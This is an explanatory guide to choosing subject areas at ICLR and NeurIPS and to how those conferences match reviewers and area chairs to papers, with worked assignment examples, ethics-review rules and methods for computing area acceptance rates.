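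The choice between interpretability and safety depends on what the researchers want to claim. If they claim that a particular direction in a model's activations causes refusal, interpretability specialists would know what else to check, and those checks matter more to the claim than knowledge of jailbreaks. They might check whether adding a random direction of the same size also makes the model refuse, or whether removing the original direction stops refusals only because it damages the model.

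The safety area becomes the better choice if the researchers use the result to build a defence. Safety reviewers would then expect them to compare the defence with others, test it against attackers who know how it works, and measure how often it blocks harmless requests.

The main risk of choosing the safety area for a pure interpretability study is that reviewers might expect robustness to attacks even though the paper proposes no defence. A review that complains about a high attack success rate, when the researchers removed the refusals on purpose, would be a clear sign of a mismatch. Interpretability reviewers may instead object that the method is well known and refusal is just one more behaviour to try it on. The authors would need to explain what they learned about refusal that earlier work had missed.

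Similar papers can have different primary areas. *Addition Circuit*, which identifies the parts of language models that add numbers, is under interpretability. *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, which changes a model's internal activity to help it write proofs, is under neurosymbolic and hybrid systems. That choice makes sense if the paper's main claim is about better proofs. By the same logic, a refusal study whose main result is a better-protected chatbot should go under safety.

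NeurIPS authors might choose language models or deep learning as the topic, and General as the contribution type. If the study overturned a popular explanation of how refusal works, Negative Results would also be an option.

### A differential-privacy proof

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of an algorithm can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single person's record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

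Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without the person's record, so an observer learns little about that person. If an author proves that a common training method satisfies this condition with a smaller ε than anyone had shown before, the method's known privacy guarantee becomes stronger even though the algorithm stays the same.

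The ICLR safety area has privacy in its title, and it is a good choice for a proof about differentially private training if the difficult part is specific to privacy, such as how privacy losses add up over thousands of training steps. But many researchers in the area work on quite different things. Neither of the two privacy papers in the sample lists differential privacy as a keyword, and most of the other 16 papers are experimental. Learning theory may be better if the proof relies on general tools from probability, and optimization may be better if it depends on how the training algorithm moves towards a solution.

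*Stability and Generalization for Bellman Residuals* proves a result about a reinforcement learning method, but its authors chose learning theory over reinforcement learning as the area, apparently to get reviewers who could check the proof.

The clearest warning sign in the reviews would be that nobody had carefully checked the proof. On the NeurIPS form, a confidence of 3 or lower means that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics, so if every reviewer gives a 3 or lower, none of them did, however positive their scores. Requests for experiments on large language models would also suggest that the reviewers were more used to experimental papers. Comments on individual steps of the proof are better evidence than confidence scores, which NeurIPS warns area chairs may reflect personality more than anything else.

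At NeurIPS, "Theory" is both a topic in the 2026 public list and a contribution type. An author can choose Theory as the type even under another topic, and it is the right type for this paper. The guidelines also ask for the intuition behind a proof before the technical details, which could help any reviewers who know privacy better than the particular mathematics.

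## How reviewers are matched to a paper

At NeurIPS 2024, software scored each pairing of paper and reviewer by comparing the paper's text with the reviewer's past work and adding the reviewer's bid. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), who described the process on the NeurIPS blog, name no other inputs to the score. The primary area played no part in it, so the wording of a paper's title and abstract probably did more to attract suitable reviewers that year than the choice of area.

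Some conferences use subject areas to match reviewers to papers, though this varies by year. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer Review Assignment Strategies in Computer Science* (Saveski, Jecmen et al.) lists three main sources of data for assigning reviewers: the text, the bids, and the overlap between the topics authors choose and the areas reviewers say they know. ICML asked its 2026 reviewers to bid and to indicate their areas of expertise.

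### Affinity scores

An affinity score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how closely a paper's text resembles a reviewer's past papers. Early systems compared words, so two papers scored highly if they shared terms that were rare elsewhere. This works badly when people use different words for the same idea, such as "scheming" and "deceptive alignment" in safety research.

Newer systems use language models that turn each paper into a vector, a long list of numbers. The models are trained on citations, so papers that cite each other get similar vectors. In *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually*, OpenReview recommends combining two such models, SPECTER2 and SciNCL. Its sample code in *Computing Affinity Scores and Conflicts for Large Venues* uses the same pair.

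To score a reviewer, the software collects the publications on their OpenReview profile, except any that the reviewer has chosen to exclude. The model then computes a vector for each publication and for the submission, typically from the title and abstract. A common measure of how close two vectors u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

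Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a submission has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and a reviewer has written one paper on deception, at (0.8, 0.6), and one on privacy, at (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the deception paper and 0.6 for the privacy paper. The reviewer scores 0.96 if the software keeps only the best match and 0.78 if it takes the average. This difference matters most for reviewers who have recently changed subject, who are probably common in a field as young as AI safety.

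Organisers can also give some publications more weight, for example by counting papers on OpenReview twice as much as others. Weighting doesn't help reviewers with no publications on their profile, so safety researchers who mainly write blog posts and company reports may look less expert than they are.

### Bids

Reviewers for NeurIPS 2024 could bid on papers at five levels, from "Very Low" to "Very High". The software turned each bid into a number, treating a missing bid as neutral, and added it to the affinity score to get the similarity between a reviewer and a paper. A "Very High" bid could therefore match a reviewer to a paper even when their affinity score was zero, and Xu and colleagues found some such matches.

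Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, raise the affinity score to a power that depends on the bid. The power is 0.25 for an eager reviewer, 1 for someone who hasn't bid, and 20 for someone unwilling. An affinity of 0.6 becomes about 0.88 with an eager bid and almost 0 with an unwilling one. An affinity of 0 stays at 0, however eager the reviewer is. The additive NeurIPS method seems better for new subjects, whose experts may have few publications on record.

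Bids also depend partly on affinity scores, because a reviewer who is shown unsuitable papers has less chance to bid on suitable ones. Some ICML 2026 reviewers saw lists of papers far from their field when they came to bid. ICML said that it had probably added these reviewers after computing the scores, and that their lists would improve once it recomputed the scores.

### The assignment problem

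A conference can't simply give every paper its closest reviewers, because some people would end up with far too many papers. The usual approach is to choose the assignment with the highest total similarity:

maximise Σₚ Σᵣ S(p, r) × x(p, r)

subject to

- Σᵣ x(p, r) = ℓ(p) for every paper p
- Σₚ x(p, r) ≤ u(r) for every reviewer r
- x(p, r) = 0 if reviewer r has a conflict of interest with paper p

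S(p, r) is the similarity between paper p and reviewer r, and x(p, r) is 1 if reviewer r is assigned to paper p and 0 otherwise. Each paper p needs exactly ℓ(p) reviewers, and each reviewer r takes at most u(r) papers.

Computers can solve this quickly even for very large conferences. Cui and colleagues tried it on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers, about the size of NeurIPS 2025, and it took just under ten minutes. They first made the problem smaller by keeping only the 1,000 closest reviewers for each paper and the 1,000 closest papers for each reviewer.

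### A small case by hand

Suppose a tiny conference has three papers: the student's study of test detection, a paper on monitoring AI agents that write code, and a differential-privacy proof. Each paper needs two reviewers, and each of the four reviewers can take at most two papers. The similarities below are invented. No reviewer has bid yet, so they are just affinity scores.

| Reviewer's field | Test detection | Agent monitoring | Privacy proof |
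|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| AI agents | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Training methods | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If each paper gets its two closest reviewers, the total is (0.8 + 0.7) + (0.8 + 0.7) + (0.9 + 0.5) = 4.4. But the deception researcher then has three papers, one more than she is allowed, so another reviewer has to replace her on one of them.

In each case the best replacement is the training researcher. The swap would lower the total by 0.2 for test detection (0.8 − 0.6), 0.3 for agent monitoring (0.7 − 0.4) and 0.1 for the privacy proof (0.5 − 0.4). Taking the deception researcher off the privacy proof gives 4.3, the highest total of any valid assignment, because she has to miss at least one paper and 0.1 is the smallest possible loss.

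Now suppose she bids for the privacy proof and the bid is worth 0.5. Her similarity with that paper rises to 1.0, and taking her off it would reduce the total similarity by 0.6. Taking her off test detection now reduces the total least, so the student loses the reviewer who knows most about deception because she bid on someone else's paper.

### Adding the subject area

*How to Make Assignments using Subject Areas*, an OpenReview guide, explains how organisers can add subject areas to the calculation. Authors choose an area when they submit, and reviewers choose the areas they are qualified to review when they register. The software adds 1 to the similarity if the areas match. Affinity scores run from 0 to 1, so a reviewer in the right area with a low affinity score will usually outrank a reviewer from another area with a high one.

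Suppose the conference in the case above uses ICLR's areas and there is no bid. The deception researcher and the privacy researcher both choose the safety area, because its title covers both subjects. The AI agents researcher chooses language models, and the training researcher chooses optimization. The privacy proof is in the safety area, and the agent-monitoring paper is under language models. The student can choose either area.

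| Paper | No area term | Student chooses safety | Student chooses language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test detection | Deception, AI agents | Deception, privacy | AI agents, training methods |
| Agent monitoring | AI agents, deception | AI agents, training methods | AI agents, deception |
| Privacy proof | Privacy, training methods | Privacy, deception | Privacy, deception |
| Total affinity | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

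If the student chooses safety, the privacy researcher's score for the paper rises from 0.4 to 1.4, while the AI agents researcher stays at 0.7 and is no longer assigned to it. The agent-monitoring paper also loses the deception researcher, who now gets a bonus for the privacy proof and is assigned to that instead. Someone who works on training methods replaces her. Both safety papers lose a well-matched reviewer because one category covers both deception and privacy.

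If the student chooses language models, the paper regains the AI agents researcher as a reviewer but loses the deception researcher to the other two papers. Neither choice gives the paper both reviewers it would have had without the area term.

If the student chooses safety and the bonus for an area match is less than 0.2, the assignment is the same as without areas. The case exaggerates the problem because it has so few reviewers. A large conference may have plenty of deception researchers in the safety area, and affinity scores would then help distinguish them from the privacy researchers.

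An area term can also correct mistakes in the text comparison. *Representation Alignment for Generation*, the image-generation paper filed under generative models, shares some vocabulary with alignment papers, and matching by area could make it less likely to go to safety reviewers. The area term works best when areas are narrow enough that people in them can judge each other's papers.

A conference could also use areas to give each paper reviewers with different expertise. Cui and colleagues describe an optional reward for assigning a paper reviewers from different groups, such as regions, levels of seniority or areas of expertise. A safety paper on reinforcement learning might then get one reviewer from safety and one from reinforcement learning. Their experiments used geographic regions, so they don't show how well this would work with subject areas.

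### The NeurIPS 2024 assignment

In earlier years NeurIPS chose the assignment with the highest total similarity. In 2024 it added randomness, mainly to prevent collusion. Several computer science conferences had discovered groups of reviewers and authors who arranged to review each other's papers favourably. If the software always picks the highest total, a reviewer who bids "Very High" on a friend's paper has a good chance of getting it. Drawing at random from many good assignments makes this tactic less reliable. Randomness also brings in a wider range of reviewers and makes it harder for authors to guess who is reviewing their papers.

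With this method, x(p, r) becomes the probability that a reviewer gets a paper, and the software maximises the sum of S(p, r) × f(x(p, r)). Cui and colleagues give the function for NeurIPS 2024 and 2025 as f(x) = x − 0.1x². Each increase in probability adds slightly less to the sum than the last, so reviewers with similar scores share the chance of getting a paper. For example, if two reviewers with similarities of 1.0 and 0.9 compete for one place, their chances are about 74% and 26%. At NeurIPS 2024, no reviewer had more than a 90% chance of getting any one paper.

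Xu and colleagues found that the randomised assignment kept 98% of the total similarity of the best possible assignment on the same data. The number of reviewer–paper pairs with some chance of being matched rose from 62,916 to 191,266. Every pair in the final assignment had a high affinity score, a positive bid, or both, and no reviewer received a paper they had bid against.

Match quality, measured by the similarity score the software was designed to maximise, did not differ statistically between subject areas, even though some areas were much larger than others. This is some evidence against the idea that NeurIPS served certain subjects badly, but a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a good review. An area's average could also hide poor matches for some of its papers, such as a few on deception among many well-matched papers on privacy.

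The number of papers per reviewer varied by area. Reviewers in bandits, a branch of learning theory about choosing between options with uncertain rewards, had notably more papers each than reviewers overall. Xu and colleagues concluded that NeurIPS needed to recruit more bandits reviewers. A shortage of experts can therefore lead to a heavier workload for reviewers even when the matches look good.

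Some reviewers received one paper or none. Most of them either hadn't bid or had no affinity scores, usually because they had no past work on OpenReview. Safety researchers from outside academic machine learning could easily be in this position. They can make themselves easier to match by adding their publications to OpenReview and bidding.

Reviewers' confidence also varied, and was lower in theoretical areas such as learning theory and causal inference. Xu and colleagues suspect that theory papers are harder to review and make reviewers more cautious. Low confidence in the reviews of a privacy proof is therefore not enough evidence that the software chose the wrong reviewers.

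### Less reliance on bids in 2025

For 2025, the NeurIPS program chairs put less weight on bids and relied more on OpenReview's matching system, because they had evidence that some reviewers were abusing bids. NeurIPS wrote that this change "likely introduced different types of noise" into the reviews and gave the chairs more calibration work, but they thought disrupting collusion was worth it. They didn't publish an estimate of how much noise the change added.

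A change like this may hurt safety papers more than most. A reviewer who spent years on training methods and recently started testing models for deception will have published mostly on training methods, so a bid may be the only sign that they can review a paper on deception. But collusion may be easier in a small field, where people know each other's projects and can recognise a paper without seeing the authors' names. It is hard to tell which matters more without data on the 2025 matches by subject.

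The chairs also worry that even experienced reviewers may struggle where expert communities are still emerging. This concern applies much more to some safety research than to the rest. Privacy and fairness have had specialist researchers for many years, and a conference of this size should be able to find people who can check a differential-privacy proof. Probably far fewer people have published on how to control an AI system that may be working against its operators. The closest available reviewer for a paper on that subject may be an expert on jailbreaks or software security.

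Reviewers' average self-rated confidence was above 3 out of 5 for all but one of the scored safety-area papers in the ICLR 2026 sample, which gives little sign of a general problem with matching. But most of those papers are about established subjects, and a reviewer may feel confident while missing flaws that a specialist would see.

NeurIPS called bids "an important input to the paper matching process" in its 2026 handbook, but didn't say whether they had regained the weight they had in 2024. It also warned that it could reject all papers by authors and reviewers who collude, and that it would inform their institutions.

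### Reviewer assignment at ICLR

ICLR gives its area chairs a larger part in choosing reviewers. For the 2025 conference, ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* asked each area chair to recommend reviewers for their papers. Area chairs could skip this step, and ICLR would then assign reviewers based only on the reviewers' research profiles.

For 2026, ICLR automatically assigned three reviewers to each paper. According to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs (SACs), the area chair (AC) could replace up to two of them and had to add a fourth by hand, so an AC could choose up to three of a paper's four reviewers. SACs were to check that every paper had four qualified reviewers and help ACs who couldn't find one.

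Each AC had about 12 papers and had to find about 12 additional reviewers in a few days. If the software missed the right reviewers for a safety paper, the AC could add one at this stage, provided the AC knew who they were. An AC who works on image generation may not know anyone who studies deception, and might rely on the same affinity scores used to choose the first three reviewers.

The 2026 totals suggest that ICLR mostly achieved its aim of four reviews per paper. ICLR reported 76,139 reviews. If that count includes reviews of papers that were later withdrawn, it comes to about four for each of the 18,805 papers that received a decision or were withdrawn. The average reviewer also wrote about four reviews.

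ICLR also used negative bids, in which reviewers say which papers they do not want to review. For 2026, the SAC guide scheduled the first assignment of papers for 28 September 2025 and the deadline for negative bids for 1 October, and ACs were to confirm or adjust the assignments on 5 October. Because negative bids were due after the first assignment, they could remove an unsuitable reviewer but wouldn't bring in a keen specialist whom the software had overlooked.

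ICLR's reviewer guide for the same conference was less clear. It included an instruction to "bid on papers" between 28 September and 4 October, but didn't mention that the bids were negative. The bidding on abstracts for 2027 suggests that positive bids may matter again, though ICLR's author guidelines don't describe the available bid levels.

An informative abstract helps with both text comparison and bids. For the student's paper, "We study whether language models deceive users more often when they do not detect a test" would be more useful than "We study the robustness of model behaviour across contexts". A deception researcher would recognise the first as relevant, and the software would probably match it to that researcher.

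### What is not public about the role of the area

ICLR has not published the formula it uses to match reviewers to papers. Its 2026 guides for reviewers and senior area chairs describe bids and manual changes but don't mention the primary area as a factor in choosing reviewers. "Research profiles" in the 2025 guidelines could mean publications alone, but an OpenReview profile also has a section where people list their expertise, and ICLR might have used that too.

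The formula NeurIPS used in 2024 is public, but it may not apply to 2026 because of changes since then. NeurIPS has not said how much bids now count or whether the formula now uses a paper's primary area. The conference does group papers under ACs by subject area, which could indirectly affect who reviews a paper, because ACs are responsible for recommending reviewers.

The area might also influence bids. If reviewers can see a paper's area or filter the list by it, a safety label could attract some and put off others. The area would then affect the match even under the 2024 formula, which doesn't include it.

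Outsiders can't settle these questions from the public record, because reviewers are anonymous at both conferences. The organisers could answer at least part of them without much work. Xu and colleagues ran the older algorithm on the 2024 data to see how the assignment would have differed. A conference that uses an area term could similarly rerun its assignment with the areas changed or removed, and report how many safety papers would have had different reviewers.

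## How area chairs are grouped by subject and agree on standards

The clearest documented effect of a paper's subject area is on who oversees its reviews. For 2026, NeurIPS planned to give each area chair (AC) papers from a single subject area "as far as possible", and to group senior area chairs (SACs) with ACs in the same area. ICLR has described a different system, which assigns papers to ACs based on their own research.

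### How papers reach area chairs

The NeurIPS rule was probably new in 2026, since neither NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* nor its *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* mentions keeping an AC's papers within one subject. Under the AC guidelines, ACs had five days in May to bid on papers, and their bids were an important input to the matching. The SAC guidelines required SACs to keep their OpenReview profiles up to date so that NeurIPS could give them "relevant ACs to work with".

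NeurIPS introduced the change in a pilot meant to give area chairs more responsibility for standards. It also planned live and written discussions, to be held before the submission deadline, in which area chairs would define the core standards of their own research communities. For instance, safety researchers might agree on whether a study of deception has to test models from more than one company.

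ICLR told its 2025 area chairs that they would each receive a batch of papers "based on your research profile". Its 2024 calendar included about a week for area chairs to bid on papers, but the 2025 and 2026 calendars include no bidding period for them. ICLR's guides for senior area chairs for 2025 (ICLR, 2024) and 2026 contain no rule about subject areas.

| Conference | How ACs get papers | How SACs get ACs | Planned ACs per SAC |
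|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Matching that includes the ACs' bids | By the SAC's profile | About 10 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | From one subject area, as far as possible | By shared subject area, as far as possible | About 10 |
| ICLR 2025 | By the AC's research profile | By the SAC's profile | About 10 |
| ICLR 2026 | Unknown, but probably as in 2025 | By the SAC's profile | About 15 |

Under ICLR's system, an area chair who has published on reinforcement learning and reward hacking might get papers from the reinforcement learning, safety and language model areas. The author's choice of area may therefore make little difference to which area chair gets the paper.

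It is unclear whether ICLR changed this for 2027. ICLR doesn't mention AC assignment in its author guidelines for that year, and it doesn't appear to have published 2027 guides for ACs or SACs.

The NeurIPS rule doesn't necessarily bring safety papers together. Unless the 2026 submission form has a safety option, authors will have submitted their safety papers under several subjects, so ACs from different fields will handle them. The handbook also doesn't define "subject area". It most likely means the primary area, but NeurIPS could have sorted papers by their text instead.

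### From the area chair's recommendation to the decision

Suppose the student's paper gets scores of 5, 4 and 2 out of 6 at NeurIPS 2026. The reviewer who gave it a 2 thinks the models treated the test scenarios as fiction, so their false statements don't count as deception.

The area chair (AC) first has to decide whether this objection is critical and, if it is, include it in the initial meta-review, which the authors see before they reply. NeurIPS told ACs that by writing this meta-review they were "effectively making a promise to the authors", who need not worry about objections the AC leaves out. If the authors resolve every question in it, the AC should be ready to accept the paper.

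After the reply and discussion, the AC writes a final meta-review that recommends acceptance or rejection, or calls the paper borderline. NeurIPS asks ACs to take a decisive stand on borderline papers where they can. An AC who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers has to justify the decision as thoroughly as in a full review, and should consider asking for an extra review. The student's reviewers disagree, so this AC has more freedom.

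The SAC then reads the meta-reviews and meets the ACs, individually or in groups. ACs can also meet in pairs once the SAC has checked for conflicts of interest. These meetings are the main opportunity to compare similar papers. If another AC in the group wants to reject a deception study because its models may have been role-playing, the SAC can ask why the student's paper should be accepted. Perhaps the student ran a check that the other authors didn't. If not, one of the ACs may need to change their recommendation.

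Finally, the SAC takes the proposed decisions to the program chairs. In 2025, NeurIPS scheduled one week for SACs and ACs to agree on decisions and two weeks for SACs to discuss them with the program chairs. Each SAC had about 108 papers, or about 15 a day in the first week. The program chairs looked at many of the papers whose decisions didn't fit their scores, but NeurIPS acknowledged that they didn't have time to check them all.

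ICLR's process is similar, partly because ICLR adapted its 2024 SAC guide from a NeurIPS page. For 2025, ICLR added a required online meeting between the AC and the reviewers of each borderline paper. The program chairs identified these papers mainly by the level and spread of their scores, and expected three or four per AC. ACs could give less weight to a reviewer who refused to attend.

ICLR's senior area chairs check all the meta-reviews for a uniform standard. They must then be ready to discuss with the program chairs every borderline paper and every case where the area chair disagrees with the reviewers. ICLR had 1,634 area chairs in 2026 and originally set aside one week in January for these discussions. If each area chair had three borderline papers, there would have been about 4,900. The program chairs couldn't have read most of those closely, so the senior area chair's view probably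 settles most of them.

Neither conference appears to give area chairs (ACs) an acceptance quota. ICLR didn't share the distribution of scores with its 2025 ACs because it didn't want them to fit their decisions to a curve. NeurIPS lets reviewers recommend accepting or rejecting every paper they receive, and its program chairs found that space at the venue had a negligible effect on decisions in 2025. A paper therefore doesn't have to be rejected because others in its AC's batch are strong, though the AC might still judge it more harshly next to several excellent papers.

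The OpenReview leak disrupted calibration at ICLR 2026, because every paper got a new AC. In its response to the leak, ICLR (2025) said it had put the ACs into groups of three and encouraged them to consult each other on hard cases. It didn't say whether the members of a group worked on the same subject. If they didn't, an AC with a difficult safety paper may have had nobody in the group who knew the field.

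For 2027, ICLR allowed one week between the end of the reviewers' discussion and the announcement of decisions, compared with the roughly six weeks it originally planned for 2026. SACs may have started comparing papers earlier, but they will have had little time to reconsider a standard if they found that ACs were applying it differently.

### How many chairs an area would need

The ICLR 2026 totals allow a rough estimate of how many people would set the standard for an area if ICLR adopted the NeurIPS rule. ICLR isn't known to group its area chairs by area, and the area size used here is a round number chosen for illustration.

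Each AC had about 12 papers, so an area with 1,500 papers would need

1,500 / 12 = 125 ACs.

ICLR's guide planned on about 15 ACs for each SAC, so the area would need

125 / 15 ≈ 8.3 SACs,

which means eight or nine people. At the actual ratio of about 21 ACs per SAC, the area would have only six. With the 2025 NeurIPS ratios of 13 papers per AC and eight ACs per SAC, the same area would have about 14 SACs.

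The area's few SACs would have a lot of influence over borderline papers. If each AC had three such papers, the area would have about 375, or 45 for each SAC at the planned ratio. Suppose the SACs would normally accept half of them, and the area's overall acceptance rate matches ICLR's 27.4%. If all the SACs became slightly stricter and accepted 40% of borderline papers, the area would lose about 38 acceptances and its rate would fall to 24.9%. If only one SAC became stricter, the area would lose four or five acceptances and its rate would fall by 0.3 percentage points.

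So a single strict SAC has little effect on an area of this size compared with a standard that all its SACs share, and grouping is meant to produce shared standards.

### Arguments for grouping

An area chair who knows the subject can more easily tell when the reviewers are wrong. NeurIPS expects area chairs to be able to argue about the technical content of their papers. In the student's case, a specialist would know whether possible role-playing is a fatal flaw or a weakness that nearly every study of deception shares.

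A conference can find expert ACs without grouping papers by area. ICLR uses research profiles for this purpose, which may work better for a paper filed under an unusual area. If NeurIPS relies on the area that authors choose, a deception study filed under "Theory" would go to a theorist, but comparing texts might still find the right AC.

Grouping also lets ACs compare papers on the same subject. An AC with twelve safety papers may notice that four rely on the same unreliable test, or that a result one reviewer calls obvious is described as surprising in three other papers. An AC with a single safety paper can compare it only with papers on other subjects, which may have quite different norms about proofs, experiments or the number of models to test.

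Grouping area chairs (ACs) by subject makes it harder to compare standards between subjects. A senior area chair (SAC) who sees only safety papers can't tell whether safety ACs demand more than optimization ACs do. At ICLR, SACs also need the program chairs' approval before they discuss their ACs' papers with other SACs, so only the program chairs regularly see papers from several subjects. If they mainly check decisions that don't fit the scores, they could easily miss an area where the reviewers all score harshly, because its rejections would match its low scores.

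This seems to be a weakness of the NeurIPS rule, but a fairly easy one to fix. The program chairs could compare acceptance rates and scores across areas before finalising decisions, and have people from outside an area read a few of its borderline papers.

### Arguments against grouping

One objection is that a few people's taste could set the standard for a whole subject. If most of the ACs for safety think that only experiments on the largest models are convincing, careful work on small models will have trouble getting accepted anywhere in the area. The problem could be worse for newer ideas. NeurIPS reminds its ACs that new approaches can't match the best existing results at first.

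Personal taste also matters without grouping. A strict AC with a mixed batch is bad luck for a few authors in several fields, and those authors may do better at the next conference. With grouping, some of that bad luck could become a more consistent disadvantage for one kind of work. The discussions NeurIPS planned for its ACs should help, because a standard that many people debate before they see any papers is less likely to reflect one person's preferences. It would help more if NeurIPS published the standards, since authors could then challenge them or at least prepare for them.

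Grouping may also create more conflicts of interest in small fields. NeurIPS treats two people as conflicted if they have co-authored a paper in the last three years or recently shared an employer. Most of the ACs who know how to judge work on controlling untrusted AI systems may have written papers with each other. The SAC would then have fewer ACs to choose from, and fewer pairs who could discuss a paper together.

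The other main objection to grouping is that an AC from a broad category, such as the ICLR safety area, might know only fairness, privacy or alignment. Grouping would then give a privacy specialist a batch of safety papers mostly outside their expertise.

Suppose 60 of the 1,500 papers in the example are about deception. If ICLR assigned the area's papers to its 125 ACs at random, about 48 ACs would get at least one paper on deception, and 38 would get exactly one. Few ACs could therefore compare papers on deception with each other. If ICLR grouped the 60 papers, five ACs could handle them all under one SAC.

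A conference can do this by sorting papers within the area, using the same research profiles and text comparison that help match reviewers to papers. The mixed title therefore doesn't rule out grouping, though grouping by area alone would do little for a subject like deception. The five ACs would also have to know the subject, and for the newest parts of safety research there may not be five who do.

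### Ethics review

Safety papers can also go through ethics review, a separate check on whether research could cause harm or broke ethical rules. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2026 could flag eight kinds of major ethical concern. One was "Safety and security", and others covered privacy, discrimination and deception, so the list closely resembles the title of the ICLR safety area. But a paper shouldn't be flagged just because it studies one of these subjects. A defence against jailbreaks might raise no concern, while a language model paper that includes a tool for writing convincing scam messages should probably be flagged.

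NeurIPS expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's procedures for reporting it, which could apply to a new jailbreak of a commercial chatbot. Authors need safeguards when they release a model with a high risk of misuse, and they must pay anyone they hire to label deceptive answers at least the local minimum wage.

Authors can respond to ethics reviewers' comments on a flagged paper, and the area chair takes those comments into account. In 2024, NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, and published the ethics reviews only if the authors agreed.

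Only the program chairs, not the ethics reviewers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds. NeurIPS (2026) described such rejections as rare and for gross violations of its code of ethics. In past cases, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

Ethical problems can also affect the ordinary scores. On the NeurIPS form, a paper with an overall score of 5 or 6 should have no unaddressed ethical considerations, and having them is one possible reason for a 1. Reviewers who request an ethics review shouldn't lower their score before it takes place. If a violation is obvious, as in a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, reviewers should report it to the AC without requesting an ethics review.

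ICLR gives the AC more of the work of handling ethics concerns. When a reviewer flagged a paper for ICLR 2025, the AC had to gather the evidence and make a non-binding recommendation, and ICLR could refer the paper to an ethics board. For 2027, ICLR encourages authors to add an ethics statement if their work raises ethical questions, and gives "potentially harmful insights" as one example. The statement can be up to a page long and doesn't count towards the page limit. Researchers who submit a new jailbreak could use it to explain which details they left out and which companies they warned before submitting.

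## How to tell whether the category changes a paper's chances

Nobody appears to have published an acceptance rate or mean score for the ICLR safety area, or for the NeurIPS topics that covered safety, in 2024, 2025 or 2026. Anyone can calculate the ICLR figures from public records. Showing that the category itself changed the outcome is much harder, because the papers in it differ from other papers in many ways.

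### What to divide by

ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which is 27.4% of the 19,525 valid submissions but 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. The rates differ mostly because authors withdrew 5,042 papers. The 27.4% is easy to misread in ICLR's retrospective because it appears right after the number of decisions.

Other sources use different totals for ICLR. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists a slightly larger total and 5,340 acceptances. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, exclude papers withdrawn before receiving three reviews.

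| Denominator for ICLR 2026 | Papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paper Copilot's total | 19,814 | 27.0% |
| Valid submissions | 19,525 | 27.4% |
| Reviewed papers, including later withdrawals | 18,790 | 28.5% |
| Papers with a decision | 13,763 | 38.9% |

The gap was about as large in earlier years. In 2025, ICLR accepted 31.9% of valid submissions, or 43.0% of the papers with a decision in Paper Copilot's data. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) counts 8,629 submissions for that year, but ICLR (2025) reported 11,603 in its fact sheet. The lower count is close to the number of decisions, so it probably excludes withdrawn papers.

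Whether to count withdrawn papers matters even more when comparing areas. Suppose two areas each receive 1,000 papers and have 270 accepted, but authors withdraw 150 papers from one and 350 from the other. Both areas have an acceptance rate of 27% if withdrawn papers are counted. If they are excluded, the rates are 31.8% and 41.5%, and the area with more withdrawals looks much easier to get into.

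### Why NeurIPS is harder to study

The NeurIPS 2025 main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS. An outsider can't calculate the acceptance rate for a single subject, because rejected papers are public only if their authors agree.

Xu, Dai and colleagues tried to extend their ICLR study to NeurIPS 2024. They found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones, out of roughly 15,650 submissions. An acceptance rate calculated from those records would be 94%. Authors who agree to make a rejected paper public may also be unusual, for example because they think the reviewers were wrong. Xu, Dai and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about NeurIPS.

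OpenReview lists 755 accepted papers in the ICLR safety area for 2025 and 2026 combined, and 393 under social and economic aspects at NeurIPS 2025. Calculating an area's acceptance rate also requires the number of papers submitted to that area, which NeurIPS has and could publish.

### Calculating a rate for the ICLR safety area

For ICLR 2026, the calculation takes five steps:

1. Download the records of all submissions from OpenReview, or find a copy that someone made after the decisions. In copies from the review period, every paper still has the status "ICLR 2026 Conference Submission".
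2. Select the papers whose "primary_area" field names the ICLR safety area.
3. Count how many of them ICLR accepted, rejected and desk rejected, and how many the authors withdrew.
4. Divide the accepted papers by the sum of all four counts, and then by accepted plus rejected papers only. Report both rates.
5. Do the same for all areas together. The results should be close to 27.4% and 38.9%. If they aren't, some records are probably missing.

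An area's mean score is the average of its papers' mean ratings, excluding papers without reviews. It is useful only when compared with the conference-wide average for the same year. According to Paper Copilot, the ICLR average fell from 5.12 in 2025 to 4.21 in 2026, when ICLR used a different rating scale and the public scores predated the authors' replies. A mean of 4.6 would have been below average in 2025 but above average in 2026.

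ICLR announces its 2027 decisions on 9 December 2026, so nobody can calculate a rate for that year yet.

### Chance, and what an average hides

Suppose the safety area had 1,512 papers and ICLR accepted 27.4% of them. The usual 95% interval for a rate p among n papers is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here gives

0.274 ± 1.96 × √(0.274 × 0.726/1,512) ≈ 0.274 ± 0.022.

The interval therefore runs from about 25.2% to 29.6%. This uncertainty comes from chance in which papers people wrote that year and which reviewers those papers got, not from missing papers, since ICLR's records are close to complete.

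An area's acceptance rate could easily be two points above or below the conference average by chance. Even if every paper had the same chance of acceptance, about one of ICLR's 21 areas should fall outside its interval. Smaller groups vary much more, and for 60 papers on deception the interval would be about 11 points either side.

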